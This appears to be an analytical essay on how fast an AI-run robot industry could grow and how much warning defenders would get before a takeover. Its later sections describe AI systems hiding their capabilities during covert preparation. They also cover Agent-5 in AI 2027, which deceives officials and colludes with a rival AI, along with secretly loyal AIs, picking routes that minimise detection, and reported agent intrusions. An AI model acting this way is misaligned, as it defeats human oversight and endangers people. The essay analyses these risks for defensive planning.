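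One way to estimate how quickly factories could double is to compare their output with their value. In 2022, the value added by American manufacturing was about half the value of its buildings and equipment. If all of that output had been new buildings and equipment, the stock would have doubled in about two years. Good AI management might make this two to four times faster. The method is crude because it assumes that factories making goods such as breakfast cereal could have produced the same value of machine tools instead.

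The other method estimates how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at twice the usual pace would do $240,000 worth of work a year, and a humanoid costs roughly $100,000, so it would repay its cost in five months. But that cost applies only if the factory already exists. Building new factories fast enough would cost much more, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. Cheap AI labour then lowers it to about one year.

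Davidson and Hadshar are not entirely consistent about the doubling time. They put it at around a year in their main text, but their appendix ends with "a few years, rather than months or decades". Ten doublings would take 20 years longer at three years each than at one.

The third stage relies on smaller machines, which can reproduce faster, and eventually on nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things on an atomic scale. Davidson and Hadshar think doubling times could fall to days or weeks. Their evidence is mostly biological. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks. This shows fast reproduction is physically possible, but fruit flies eat food that other organisms have made, while an industry has to mine and refine its own materials.

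The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* has a more relevant calculation. Binder designs a solar power system with very light panels that last only a year, and finds that it could produce enough energy to build a second one, factories included, in ten days to a month. The design needs solar cells that nobody yet makes on a large scale. Binder also accepts that robots and chips might limit the economy's growth more than energy does, because their supply chains are longer.

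### Warning when the stock doubles

Davidson and Hadshar do not convert their doubling times into warning times, so the formulas and worked figures that follow are not theirs. Let h be the doubling time, S the builder's starting stock and Q the decisive stock. The number of doublings needed to get from S to Q is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio, so breakout time is

T = h × log₂(Q / S).

By Davidson and Hadshar's count, manufacturers had produced fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by 2025. Reaching 100 million would take about ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase.

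Now suppose defenders notice the buildup when it reaches a detectable stock, V. Their detection delay is D = h × log₂(V / S), and subtracting it from T leaves a warning time of

T − D = h × log₂(Q / V).

The warning time does not depend on the starting stock of robots or the start date. A builder that begins with 100 robots takes longer than one that begins with 10,000, but all the extra time passes before anyone notices. To estimate the warning time, defenders need to know how small a stock they can detect, how large a stock would be decisive and how fast the stock doubles. They do not need to know when the project began, a question that was a serious problem in estimating Iraq's breakout time.

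If the decisive stock is 1,000 times the detectable one, defenders get about ten doubling times of warning:

| Doubling time | Warning | Warning if defenders can detect half as much | Stock they must notice for a four-month response to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 years | 11 years | 79% of the decisive stock |
| 1 month | 10 months | 11 months | 6% |
| 1 week | 10 weeks | 11 weeks | 0.0006% |
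| 1 day | 10 days | 11 days | None is small enough |

Halving the smallest stock that can be detected adds only one doubling time of warning, and it might take twice as many inspectors or much better satellites. Making the industry take twice as long to double adds ten. The extra sensitivity adds a year of warning if the stock doubles every year, but only a day if it doubles every day.

Defenders who are used to steady production could easily misjudge this kind of growth. Compare a fixed set of centrifuges that will finish in ten months with a robot industry that doubles every month and will also finish in ten:

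| Months elapsed | Centrifuges, share of the goal | Robots, share of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 50% | 3% |
| 8 | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 90% | 50% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

If inspectors detect each builder when it reaches 10% of its goal, they have nine months to respond to the centrifuges and a little over three months to respond to the robots.

The formula has two important limits. If the builder starts with more than the detectable stock, defenders can see the project from the first day, and their warning is T. They might also learn of the project from a defector or a suspicious purchase before it reaches a detectable size.

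The other limit is that the doubling time may not stay constant. Manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make things as they make more of them, and robots that cost half as much to build can multiply twice as fast. From the record of other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. If the doubling time is a year when defenders notice the buildup, ten more doublings would take:

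| Doublings before growth becomes twice as fast | Warning | Length of the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Growth never speeds up | 10 years | 1 year |
| 5 | 7.5 years | 6 months |
| 3 | 5.4 years | 6 weeks |
| 1 | 2 years | Less than a day |

The last row ends with growth faster than Davidson and Hadshar think likely. In the other rows, defenders get years of warning, but most of the growth comes near the end, so a government that spent the first few years arguing would lose a disproportionate share of its warning time.

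The limited supply of energy would eventually stop the doubling on Earth. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that ground-based solar power could supply about 3,000 times the energy the economy captures now, enough for the whole economy to double between 11 and 12 times. A robot industry that starts as a tiny part of the economy could double many more times.

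### Ores, power and building time

To find out whether annual doubling is realistic, Binder used US government tables that record what some 400 industries buy from one another. For example, steelmakers buy ore, coal and electricity, and machinery makers buy steel. Companion tables list the equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out. From these tables he calculated g, the fastest rate at which the economy could grow if robots did all the work and everything the economy produced was reinvested. The doubling time is 0.693 / g, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2.

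The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts g at 0.79 a year if factories run around the clock as they would in wartime, which gives a doubling time of 10.5 months. Binder then changed the assumptions:

| One change at a time | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 10.5 months |
| Robots and computing power cost ten times as much | 18 months |
| Oil and gas extraction needs five times the equipment | 14 months |
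| Solar panels and batteries replace fossil fuels | 18 months |
| Nuclear power replaces fossil fuels | 17 months |
| Materials for buildings sit idle for two years on average | 17 months |

Running out of the best metal deposits would add only about a week to the doubling time, even though copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines might then need two or three times as much equipment, and mines for other ores about 1.5 times as much. Oil is scarcer, and building four times today's stock of factories and equipment would use up most of it, so after two doublings the economy would need to run mainly on something other than oil.

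The solar figure is probably too optimistic because it allows for only four hours of battery storage. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that this was not nearly enough, and Binder agreed. The same reader calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the economy produces, though manufacturers would use less of both as prices rose.

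None of these changes alone makes the doubling time longer than two years, and several together could still leave it under a decade. But the calculation assumes an economy that already has the right mix of industries and reinvests all its output. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months.

Construction time becomes more important as growth speeds up. Binder uses a simple model in which new equipment starts producing only after a delay, c. If the equipment would grow at a rate b without the delay, the actual rate g satisfies

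g = b × e^(−gc).

A six-month construction delay lengthens an industry's doubling time from 10.5 months to 14, or from 13 days to 72. The second industry's machines are about 25 times as productive, but it doubles only about six times as fast because most of its time goes to waiting for buildings. Very short doubling times therefore require very fast construction. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews might typically need three to six months. Doubling every few weeks would require a different kind of factory, perhaps one small enough to assemble in days.

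### Starting from today's robots

The tables describe how fast an automated economy could grow, but most of that economy does not exist yet. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, estimated how many robots the world's factories made in 2025 and how fast production had been growing:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Production doubles every |
|---|---|---|
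| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

People and existing supply chains produced this growth, so it is weak evidence of how fast robots could reproduce. Denain and Rivière also distrust the humanoid trend, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the machines for research or marketing.

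They then asked what would happen if robots suddenly became useful for most manual work at the end of 2027. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries.

The scarcest parts are reducers, precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. If every suitable reducer made today went into humanoids, there would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, and building 100 million at that rate would take 200 years. An industry that depended on outside suppliers for a part like this would stop doubling when it reached their limit. But reducers are unlikely to limit production for long, because making them does not require the extreme precision or clean rooms that chips do, and Denain and Rivière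 think output could rise 10 to 30 times under strong demand.

Advanced chips are a more plausible limit. Another reader of Binder's series thought chip production might be the main limit on annual doubling, because its supply chain is very complex and its lead times are long. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment a growing economy needs, so manufacturers could make up for long delays by expanding early. He admitted he had not studied this in detail. Despite their small share, chips could still limit growth if one or a few companies control the only machines that can make them, as ASML does now.

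The first doubling of the whole economy would also be slow. American industry makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools for rapid growth, so it would have to change what it produces. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that electricity and other utilities would take about four years to double their output and roughly two more to double it again. The number of robots would pass 20 million around the fourth year.

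An automated industry that starts much smaller can reach the same size only several years later. In Binder's simplest model, investing 13% of national income in automated industry doubles total output in about five years, while investing 0.1% doubles it in about 12. The smaller project starts with 130 times less money, so it needs about seven more doublings, which take about seven years. A modest project could therefore become very large within a decade or so, provided it could obtain parts and nobody stopped it.

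Early on, however, the industry would depend heavily on people. A small robot industry could not mine its own copper or make its own chips, so it would have to buy them, and the sellers might notice. Binder points out that if humans still did one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold, or only 4.3 doublings, before the industry needed more workers. He expects engineers to have automated the remaining tasks by then, but until they had, the workers could stop the expansion by walking out. An AI acting against human wishes would have to pay the workers, coerce them or avoid alarming them.

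### Faster and slower estimates

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* discusses AI that could keep running and expanding if every human died. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, thinks such AI will more likely than not exist within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist, doubts that robots will manage without people soon. He gives such AI less than a 10% chance of existing within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

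Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Even the slow end of that range implies fast growth. Going from one robot to 100 million takes 27 doublings, so doing it in 20 years means doubling every nine months. He is mostly sceptical about how soon a good enough prototype will exist, because today's robots have clumsy hands and break down too often.

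Breakdowns would also slow the doubling. Suppose the number of robots would double every year if none wore out. If the average robot lasts two years, doubling takes 3.6 years. If it lasts less than about 17 months, robots wear out faster than they can build replacements, and the stock shrinks. Lee also argues that much of the knowledge needed to run a chip factory is not written down, and that restarting the industry without its employees might take decades. Cotra answered that companies would train AI on such work because automating it is profitable, or that AI might be able to learn it by trial and error.

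Economists usually forecast much slower growth than any of these figures imply. Binder cites a widely read analysis by a Nobel laureate that estimated AI would add about 1% to American output over a decade. Binder objects that the analysis essentially assumed AI would get no better than it was in 2023. Such a forecast amounts to a prediction that full automation won't happen within the decade, which could be correct even if an automated industry would grow quickly.

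Benjamin Todd expects faster growth. His *How quickly could robots scale up?* starts from about 10,000 humanoids a year at $100,000 each and assumes the cost falls by 20% every time production doubles. After ten doublings, a humanoid would cost about $11,000. *Once robots can do physical jobs*, a forum version of his estimate, suggests that converted car factories might make a billion robots a year in under five years. To reach that rate, production would have to double about every three and a half months, more than twice as fast as American aircraft output did in its fastest two years of the Second World War. A billion robots a year would also be many times Denain and Rivière's highest estimates for 2030.

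In the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (2024), Shulman, a researcher, thought a machine economy might copy itself every few months. Binder estimates four to eight months if factories drop everything that serves human workers, such as offices, and use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. One of Binder's readers estimated five weeks by assuming that all the machines were a fifth of their present size, because many industrial processes run faster on a smaller scale.

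| Estimate | Doubling time | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Hadshar's appendix, taking "a few years" as three | 3 years | 30 years |
| Binder, with half of output reinvested | 20 months | 17 years |
| Davidson and Hadshar's main text | 1 year | 10 years |
| Binder, with production redesigned for robots | 4–8 months | 3–7 years |
| Shulman, taking "every few months" as three | 3 months | 2.5 years |
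| Binder's reader, with miniature machines | 5 weeks | 1 year |
| Davidson and Hadshar's final stage, taking one week | 1 week | 10 weeks |

The estimates near one year have the best support because they are based on factories that already exist, though even they assume robots as capable as human workers, which nobody can yet build. The estimates of weeks depend on machines that exist only as designs or analogies. If advanced AI could develop such machines quickly, the slower estimates could overstate how much warning defenders would get.

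### A finish line that moves

All of these warning times assume that defenders know how large a stock would be decisive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as enough technological and other superiority "to achieve complete world domination". Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes his definition and considers whether the leading country in AI could gain such an advantage through economic growth alone. In one of its scenarios, a single country controls over 99% of world output.

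Producing 99% of world output would be a very late threshold for a "decisive" capability. In a Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the idea that an economy twice the size of its rival's could gain the equivalent of 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance. A country that starts equal to the rest of the world needs one doubling to become twice as large, and between six and seven to produce 99% of the total. If its industry doubles every year, it reaches the second threshold more than five years after the first.

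The builder's rival may be growing too. Suppose the builder starts with a thousandth of the rival's industrial stock and doubles its own every year. The builder catches up in ten years if the rival stands still and in 20 if the rival doubles every two years. If the rival also doubles every year, the builder never catches up. The rival can therefore lengthen its warning by expanding its own industry, even if it can't slow the builder.

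But they would have to start early. When two equal countries have the same doubling time, the one that starts later stays behind by a constant ratio. In Binder's example, a two-year head start with annual doubling leaves the leader with four times the production. If both doubled every month, a four-month delay would leave the leader 16 times as large. Copying the leader's technology might not close the gap. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that leaks and spying happen at an ordinary human pace even when the leader progresses faster than that.

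A large industry also may not be enough to win a war. A country with thousands of nuclear weapons might deter a rival with 16 times as many factories until the rival found a way to disable those weapons. The decisive stock would then depend on whether a particular technology worked, so no one could determine it just by counting robots.

Defenders also have to decide which stock to watch. Binder's second part points out that the fastest way to end up with a lot of anything is to build factories and power plants first, and switch to the final product only near the end. A builder who wanted drones would therefore make very few of them for most of the buildup, and would instead make machine tools, steel and solar panels, as a peaceful country getting rich would.

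Suppose a country has enough industry to make 10,000 drones a month, but spends ten years using that industry to expand itself 1,000-fold instead. If it then switched everything to drones, it could make ten million a month and match Ukraine's entire 2025 output in 12 days. Retooling the factories would take longer, probably months, and might be the first clear sign of what they were for.

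## An AI that prepares in secret

A government planning to switch its factories to making drones would have to tell ministers, officers and managers, and any of them might leak the plan. An AI planning to seize power for itself would not have to tell anyone, and a small group that controlled a powerful AI could keep its plan within the group. In either of these last two cases, the decision that starts the breakout might leave no trace outside a data centre.

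### Covert preparation, then open action

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) divides an AI takeover into four phases. In the first two, researchers build an AI that can improve its own design, and it improves itself until it far surpasses people. In the third, covert preparation, the AI hides how capable it has become and pretends to be cooperative while it gathers money, computing power and human helpers. It acts openly only in the fourth, when it "has gained sufficient strength to obviate the need for secrecy". This phase might start with a sudden attack, using weapons the AI had prepared in secret. Or the AI might ignore people and cover the Earth with power plants and other installations, perhaps within days or weeks.

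Bostrom offered the details only as an illustration. He assumed that the AI had no rival of similar ability and that it had "superpowers" such as strategy and persuasion. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation.

In this scenario defenders get no warning unless the AI makes a mistake. With a growing robot industry, warning depends on the smallest stock that defenders can detect. Bostrom's AI chooses when to become visible, and waits until it has the decisive capability. If it stays hidden until then, D is at least as long as T, however long the preparation took. The defenders have already lost when the open phase begins, so the length of that phase makes little difference.

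Human conspiracies often fail because someone talks. The world learned of Iraq's crash programme after Hussein Kamel fled to Jordan, and MIRI's draft treaty would protect whistleblowers because they can expose secret work in the same way. Bostrom thought an AI would be better at keeping secrets because its parts need not have preferences of their own, so a rival would find no disgruntled employees to bribe.

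The hidden phase has no fixed length either. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that an AI that does not age could be very patient. The AI would then choose the breakout time T, so nobody could calculate it from the AI's resources. But waiting is risky. If defenders had a 10% chance of discovering the preparations each year, the AI would have a 35% chance of staying hidden for ten years and a 12% chance for 20. A rival AI might also appear, or the owners might replace the waiting AI with a newer model. Waiting decades makes sense only if the AI is very confident that it will stay hidden and survive.

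### AI 2027 and the buildup that governments ask for

In Bostrom's scenario the AI hides its preparations. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, describe a takeover in which the AI hides only its purpose, and governments help it build. The scenario has two endings. In the one where the United States and China keep racing, the most advanced American AI is called Agent-5:

| Date in the scenario | What the AI does | What most people see |
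|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to officials and generals | The best assistant they have ever had |
| 2028 | It persuades the American military to speed up an arms buildup, while Chinese AIs do the same in Beijing | An arms race and an economic boom |
| End of 2028 | AI-run economic zones make a million robots a month | More growth |
| 2029 | The American and Chinese AIs agree on a joint successor that serves them both | A peace agreement |
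| Mid-2030 | The successor kills almost everyone | The attack |

The factories are in special economic zones, where the AI plans production and officials waive the usual rules. At first, Agent-5 directs human workers through phones and glasses. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity. The zones would double their output in about a year on their own, and trade with the rest of the economy makes them grow faster.

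These figures are ambitious. A million robots a month is 12 million a year, more than the five to ten million humanoids a year that Denain and Rivière thought plausible two years later. However, they did not assume that superintelligent AI would run the factories. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that superintelligent AI could convert factories about five times as fast as countries did in the Second World War. American aircraft output doubled every eight months at its fastest, so the equivalent doubling time would be about seven weeks.

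The order of events matters more than the dates. December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have a plausible chance of keeping control, and the zones open only after that. Everyone can then watch the robots multiply for about two years, but they see a lawful project that their own governments requested. A few people warn that the AI is gathering power, but others dismiss them because their evidence is circumstantial.

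Agent-5 also lengthens the response delay, L. The officials who would have to order a response take its advice every day, and losing it would feel like working without a laptop. By 2029 people know that the AIs could overpower them, but the AIs have too much influence over political institutions for anyone to organise resistance. North Korea's neighbours could not agree on a response to its breakout either, even though North Korea was not advising them.

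The other ending shows how little an outsider could learn by counting robots. The American company slows down in late 2027 and eventually builds an AI that obeys it. The United States and China still open economic zones in February 2028, and they expect to make a million robots a month by the middle of that year. The buildup is therefore slightly faster than in the ending where the American AI kills almost everyone.

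In the slowdown ending, the useful warning comes from inside the company, before any robot factories exist. Engineers cut the link that lets copies of the suspect model share thoughts, then question older versions of it separately. Because the copies cannot agree on a story, the researchers catch them in contradictory lies. This plausibly answers Bostrom's point about loyal parts, because copies that share a goal still need to communicate to lie consistently.

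A rival AI could also have raised the alarm in the racing ending. The leading Chinese AI recognises what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same. It makes a deal with Agent-5 against both governments. If it had told Beijing instead, people would have had roughly two years of warning. The scenario therefore depends on two AIs with different goals being able to trust each other's promises.

A small group could follow much the same path as Agent-5. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that an executive and a few security staff might make an AI secretly loyal to themselves and have it pass that loyalty to its successors. Once an army had put such AIs in charge of its robots, the group would not need to build anything. In the formula T = (Q − S) / r, the group's stock S would jump to the whole robot army when it gave the order, and T could fall to almost nothing. In the slowdown ending, officials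 and executives guard against this by letting each member of the committee in charge read the others' conversations with the AI.

### Whether a takeover needs visible industry

Agent-5 supports the industrial buildup because it is cautious. It could plausibly attempt a coup at the end of 2027, but people still have more physical power and might manage to switch it off. Some people doubt that a superintelligent AI would need so much industry.

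In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI with internet access could get people to act for it. It could pay, trick, blackmail or just ask them. Crime bosses have run their organisations from prison, and a language model has already unintentionally drawn hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that did not exist. An AI could also take over existing robots. But Yudkowsky and Soares think it plausible that it would need only a couple of human assistants with access to a biological laboratory. If a weapon made on such a small scale were enough, the quantity Q would be tiny, and neither satellites nor factory inspections would reveal the work.

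The examples show that an AI could find helpers. They are much weaker evidence that a few helpers would be enough, because attracting a crowd requires no new technology.

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, describes a study he led of whether AI could drive humanity extinct through nuclear war, disease or climate change. His team concluded that even if an AI launched every nuclear weapon, some people would probably survive, because humans are too numerous and too widely spread. They thought engineered disease was a plausible threat, but the AI would also have to reach communities that isolated themselves. An AI could make the Earth uninhabitable with powerful greenhouse gases, but it would have to produce hundreds of millions of tonnes of them while evading international monitoring.

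According to Vermeer, the AI would need four things:

- the goal of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems involved
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people

His team thought an AI that lacked any one of these would fail, though someone might plausibly build one that had them all.

However, an AI would gain a decisive capability well before it could cause extinction. Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and even a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Those survivors could hardly stop an AI that controlled what was left. The obstacles the study identifies to killing the last people are therefore little help in estimating how soon an AI could overpower humanity.

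The need to keep running without people is harder for an AI to avoid. An AI that destroyed society before it had the self-sufficient industry that Cotra and Lee discuss would soon lose its electricity and spare parts. An AI would therefore have good reason to build that industry first, as in *AI 2027*, or to keep enough workers alive and under its control. This is the best argument for expecting a visible buildup, but it assumes that the AI wants to survive and judges its needs correctly.

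In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, based on how organisations adopt technology. They think people will give a system important powers only after it has proved reliable in less important work, which would give defenders years to notice problems. This argument works well for an AI that is clumsy or takes orders too literally. It works less well for Bostrom's AI, which would behave well in the less important work to gain those powers.

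*Contra EY*, an online reply to Yudkowsky, objects that he assumes an AI could carry out a physical plan without the trial and error that human inventors need. North Korea had plutonium and years to prepare, and its first nuclear test still produced less than a kiloton. An AI might replace some experiments with simulations, but it would have to check the simulations against reality. Trial and error would lengthen T but would not necessarily give defenders more warning, because a failed laboratory experiment may look like any other, while seismographs around the world detect a failed nuclear test.

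A reader of Plan A made a more practical case that an AI's buildup would probably be visible. Suppose governments feared AI so much that they had dismantled the machines that make advanced chips. A secret project might still produce an AI smarter than any other. If that AI had to build robots, use them to build better robots, and then build chips and drones, other countries would probably see the buildup and bomb it. The project could avoid this only if its AI could make overwhelming weapons in a basement, without any industry.

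The same reader thought Plan A's world would be more dangerous, because a secret AI could take over existing data centres, robots and drones. This seems right, and it explains much of the difference between the scenarios. A few thousand unexplained robots would attract attention in a world with hardly any, but in *AI 2027* factories would make that many in a few hours.

Much of the dispute is therefore about whether an AI could reach a decisive capability without relying on industry. Nobody can settle that now, because it depends on technology that nobody has built. Defenders who keep robots and chips scarce could expect a good deal of warning if the AI needs industry, but if it doesn't, they could inspect every factory and still miss the preparations.

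### How long people took to notice in 2026

Two incidents give limited evidence of how quickly people find out what AI systems have done. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after the attack began. OpenAI took longer to learn of an intrusion into an Australian government portal on 18 June, finding out in August, at least six weeks later.

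Both acts were digital, and neither produced any physical capability. A factory needs land, power and materials, so people would have more chances to notice it. But both delays come from cases that someone eventually discovered, so they leave out any that remain hidden. A six-week delay would hardly matter if an industry doubled every year, but an industry that doubled every week would grow 64-fold before anyone knew.

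### A race between concealment and detection

States have a longer record of hiding nuclear programmes. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) models how AI might change a state's chances of building a bomb unseen. AI could replace some of the experts a programme needs, and 3D printing could reduce its need for conspicuous factories and imported parts. Other states and the IAEA would also get better detection tools, such as software that searches satellite images and trade records.

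The technology that helps a secret weapons programme may improve more steadily than the technology for detecting one. Companies continuously improve general-purpose AI because it makes money, and a secret programme benefits from these improvements. Governments have usually improved detection in jumps after a crisis, as they did after discovering the extent of Iraq's nuclear programme in 1991.

The model gives concealment a score, C, and detection a score, M. Concealment starts at 20 and follows an S-shaped curve towards a limit of 120:

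C = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt)),

where t is the number of years and g sets the speed. Detection starts at 50, rises to 55 after three years and reaches 59 after seven. The chance that a secret programme is caught is

0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4(C − M))).

The chance of detection is 98% if the detection score is ten points higher than the concealment score, 55% if the scores are equal, and 12% if the concealment score is ten points higher. It never falls below 10%, because a secret programme can always make a mistake.

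Allison and Herzog assume one secret attempt every 20 years on average, supposing that about ten technically capable countries each have a 0.5% chance of trying in any year. The rate also roughly matches the two new secret programmes they count as discovered between 1991 and 2024.

Detection gets worse so abruptly once concealment takes the lead that the result depends almost entirely on how many years that lead lasts. Each of those years adds about 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.045, undetected attempts:

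| Scenario | Doubling time behind the growth rate | Years out of ten in which concealment leads | Undetected attempts expected in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 36 months | 3.7 | 0.17 |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 5.6 | 0.26 |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 8.9 | 0.40 |

Allison and Herzog then add a crash programme that improves detection sooner and by much more, raising its score to 82 within six years. They also test "opportunism", in which states make up to four times as many attempts once concealment is far ahead. The chance of at least one undetected attempt in ten years becomes:

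| Scenario | Ordinary detection | Crash programme | Ordinary detection, with opportunism | Crash programme, with opportunism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Disruptive AI | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

The crash programme works very well against slow progress in AI but does almost nothing against the fastest progress unless opportunism is a factor. In the transformative scenario, concealment overtakes ordinary detection in month 13 and the crash programme in month 17, so the extra spending delays it by four months. When AI advances that fast, Allison and Herzog think controls on the AI itself, or measures that make states less eager for a bomb, would do more good.

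The 0.3% figure is so low partly because the calculation stops after ten years. On the same formulas, concealment would overtake detection about four months later, so without further improvements the crash programme mostly postpones the risk. The paper also wrongly claims that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the number of undetected attempts in the fastest scenarios. Its formula gives a reduction of only about 6%.

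Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to structure the problem, not as a forecast, and they chose scores that seemed plausible. They also cite the argument that states may struggle to use new technology in a weapons programme, as they often have before. Iraq, for example, had centrifuge designs but could not make enough good rotors. Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI will be easier to adopt because most states already have people who use it.

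The model also does not estimate the detection delay, D. It treats a programme as either caught or not, so catching one a week before the bomb is ready counts the same as catching it in the first month. It covers only states that use AI as a tool and excludes an autonomous superintelligence with goals of its own, which Allison and Herzog regard as a different class of risk. The model still gives a reason not to rely on past success in detecting secret programmes, because AI could both shorten T and lengthen D.

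### Known routes and hidden ones

An analyst can calculate a breakout time only for a route that someone has thought of. This is a modest problem for nuclear weapons, because there are only a few ways to get the material for a bomb. But an AI seeking decisive capability might build robots, take over an existing army, win control of a government or use something nobody has invented yet.

It would also have no reason to choose the fastest route if another gave defenders less warning. Suppose it had three, with these invented times:

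| Route | Breakout time | Detection delay | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own robot industry | 10 years | 2 years | 8 years |
| Factories that governments invite it to build | 3 years | 2.5 years | 6 months |
| Hidden work with a few helpers | 5 years | More than 5 years | None |

An analyst who knew only about the factories and the robot industry would expect at least six months of warning. The hidden work takes two years longer than the invited factories but gives no warning. If the AI picks the route that gives defenders the least warning, routes the analyst overlooked can make the actual warning shorter than the analyst expects, but not longer.

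Bostrom argued that any plan people can describe shows only the minimum speed at which an AI could act, because a superintelligence might find a quicker one. Estimates for the known routes can also be too short, since robots break down, experiments fail and people refuse to help. But broken robots would not slow an AI that had found a way to do without them. A computed breakout time for an AI that prepares in secret therefore covers only the known routes, and it may overstate the warning that defenders would get.
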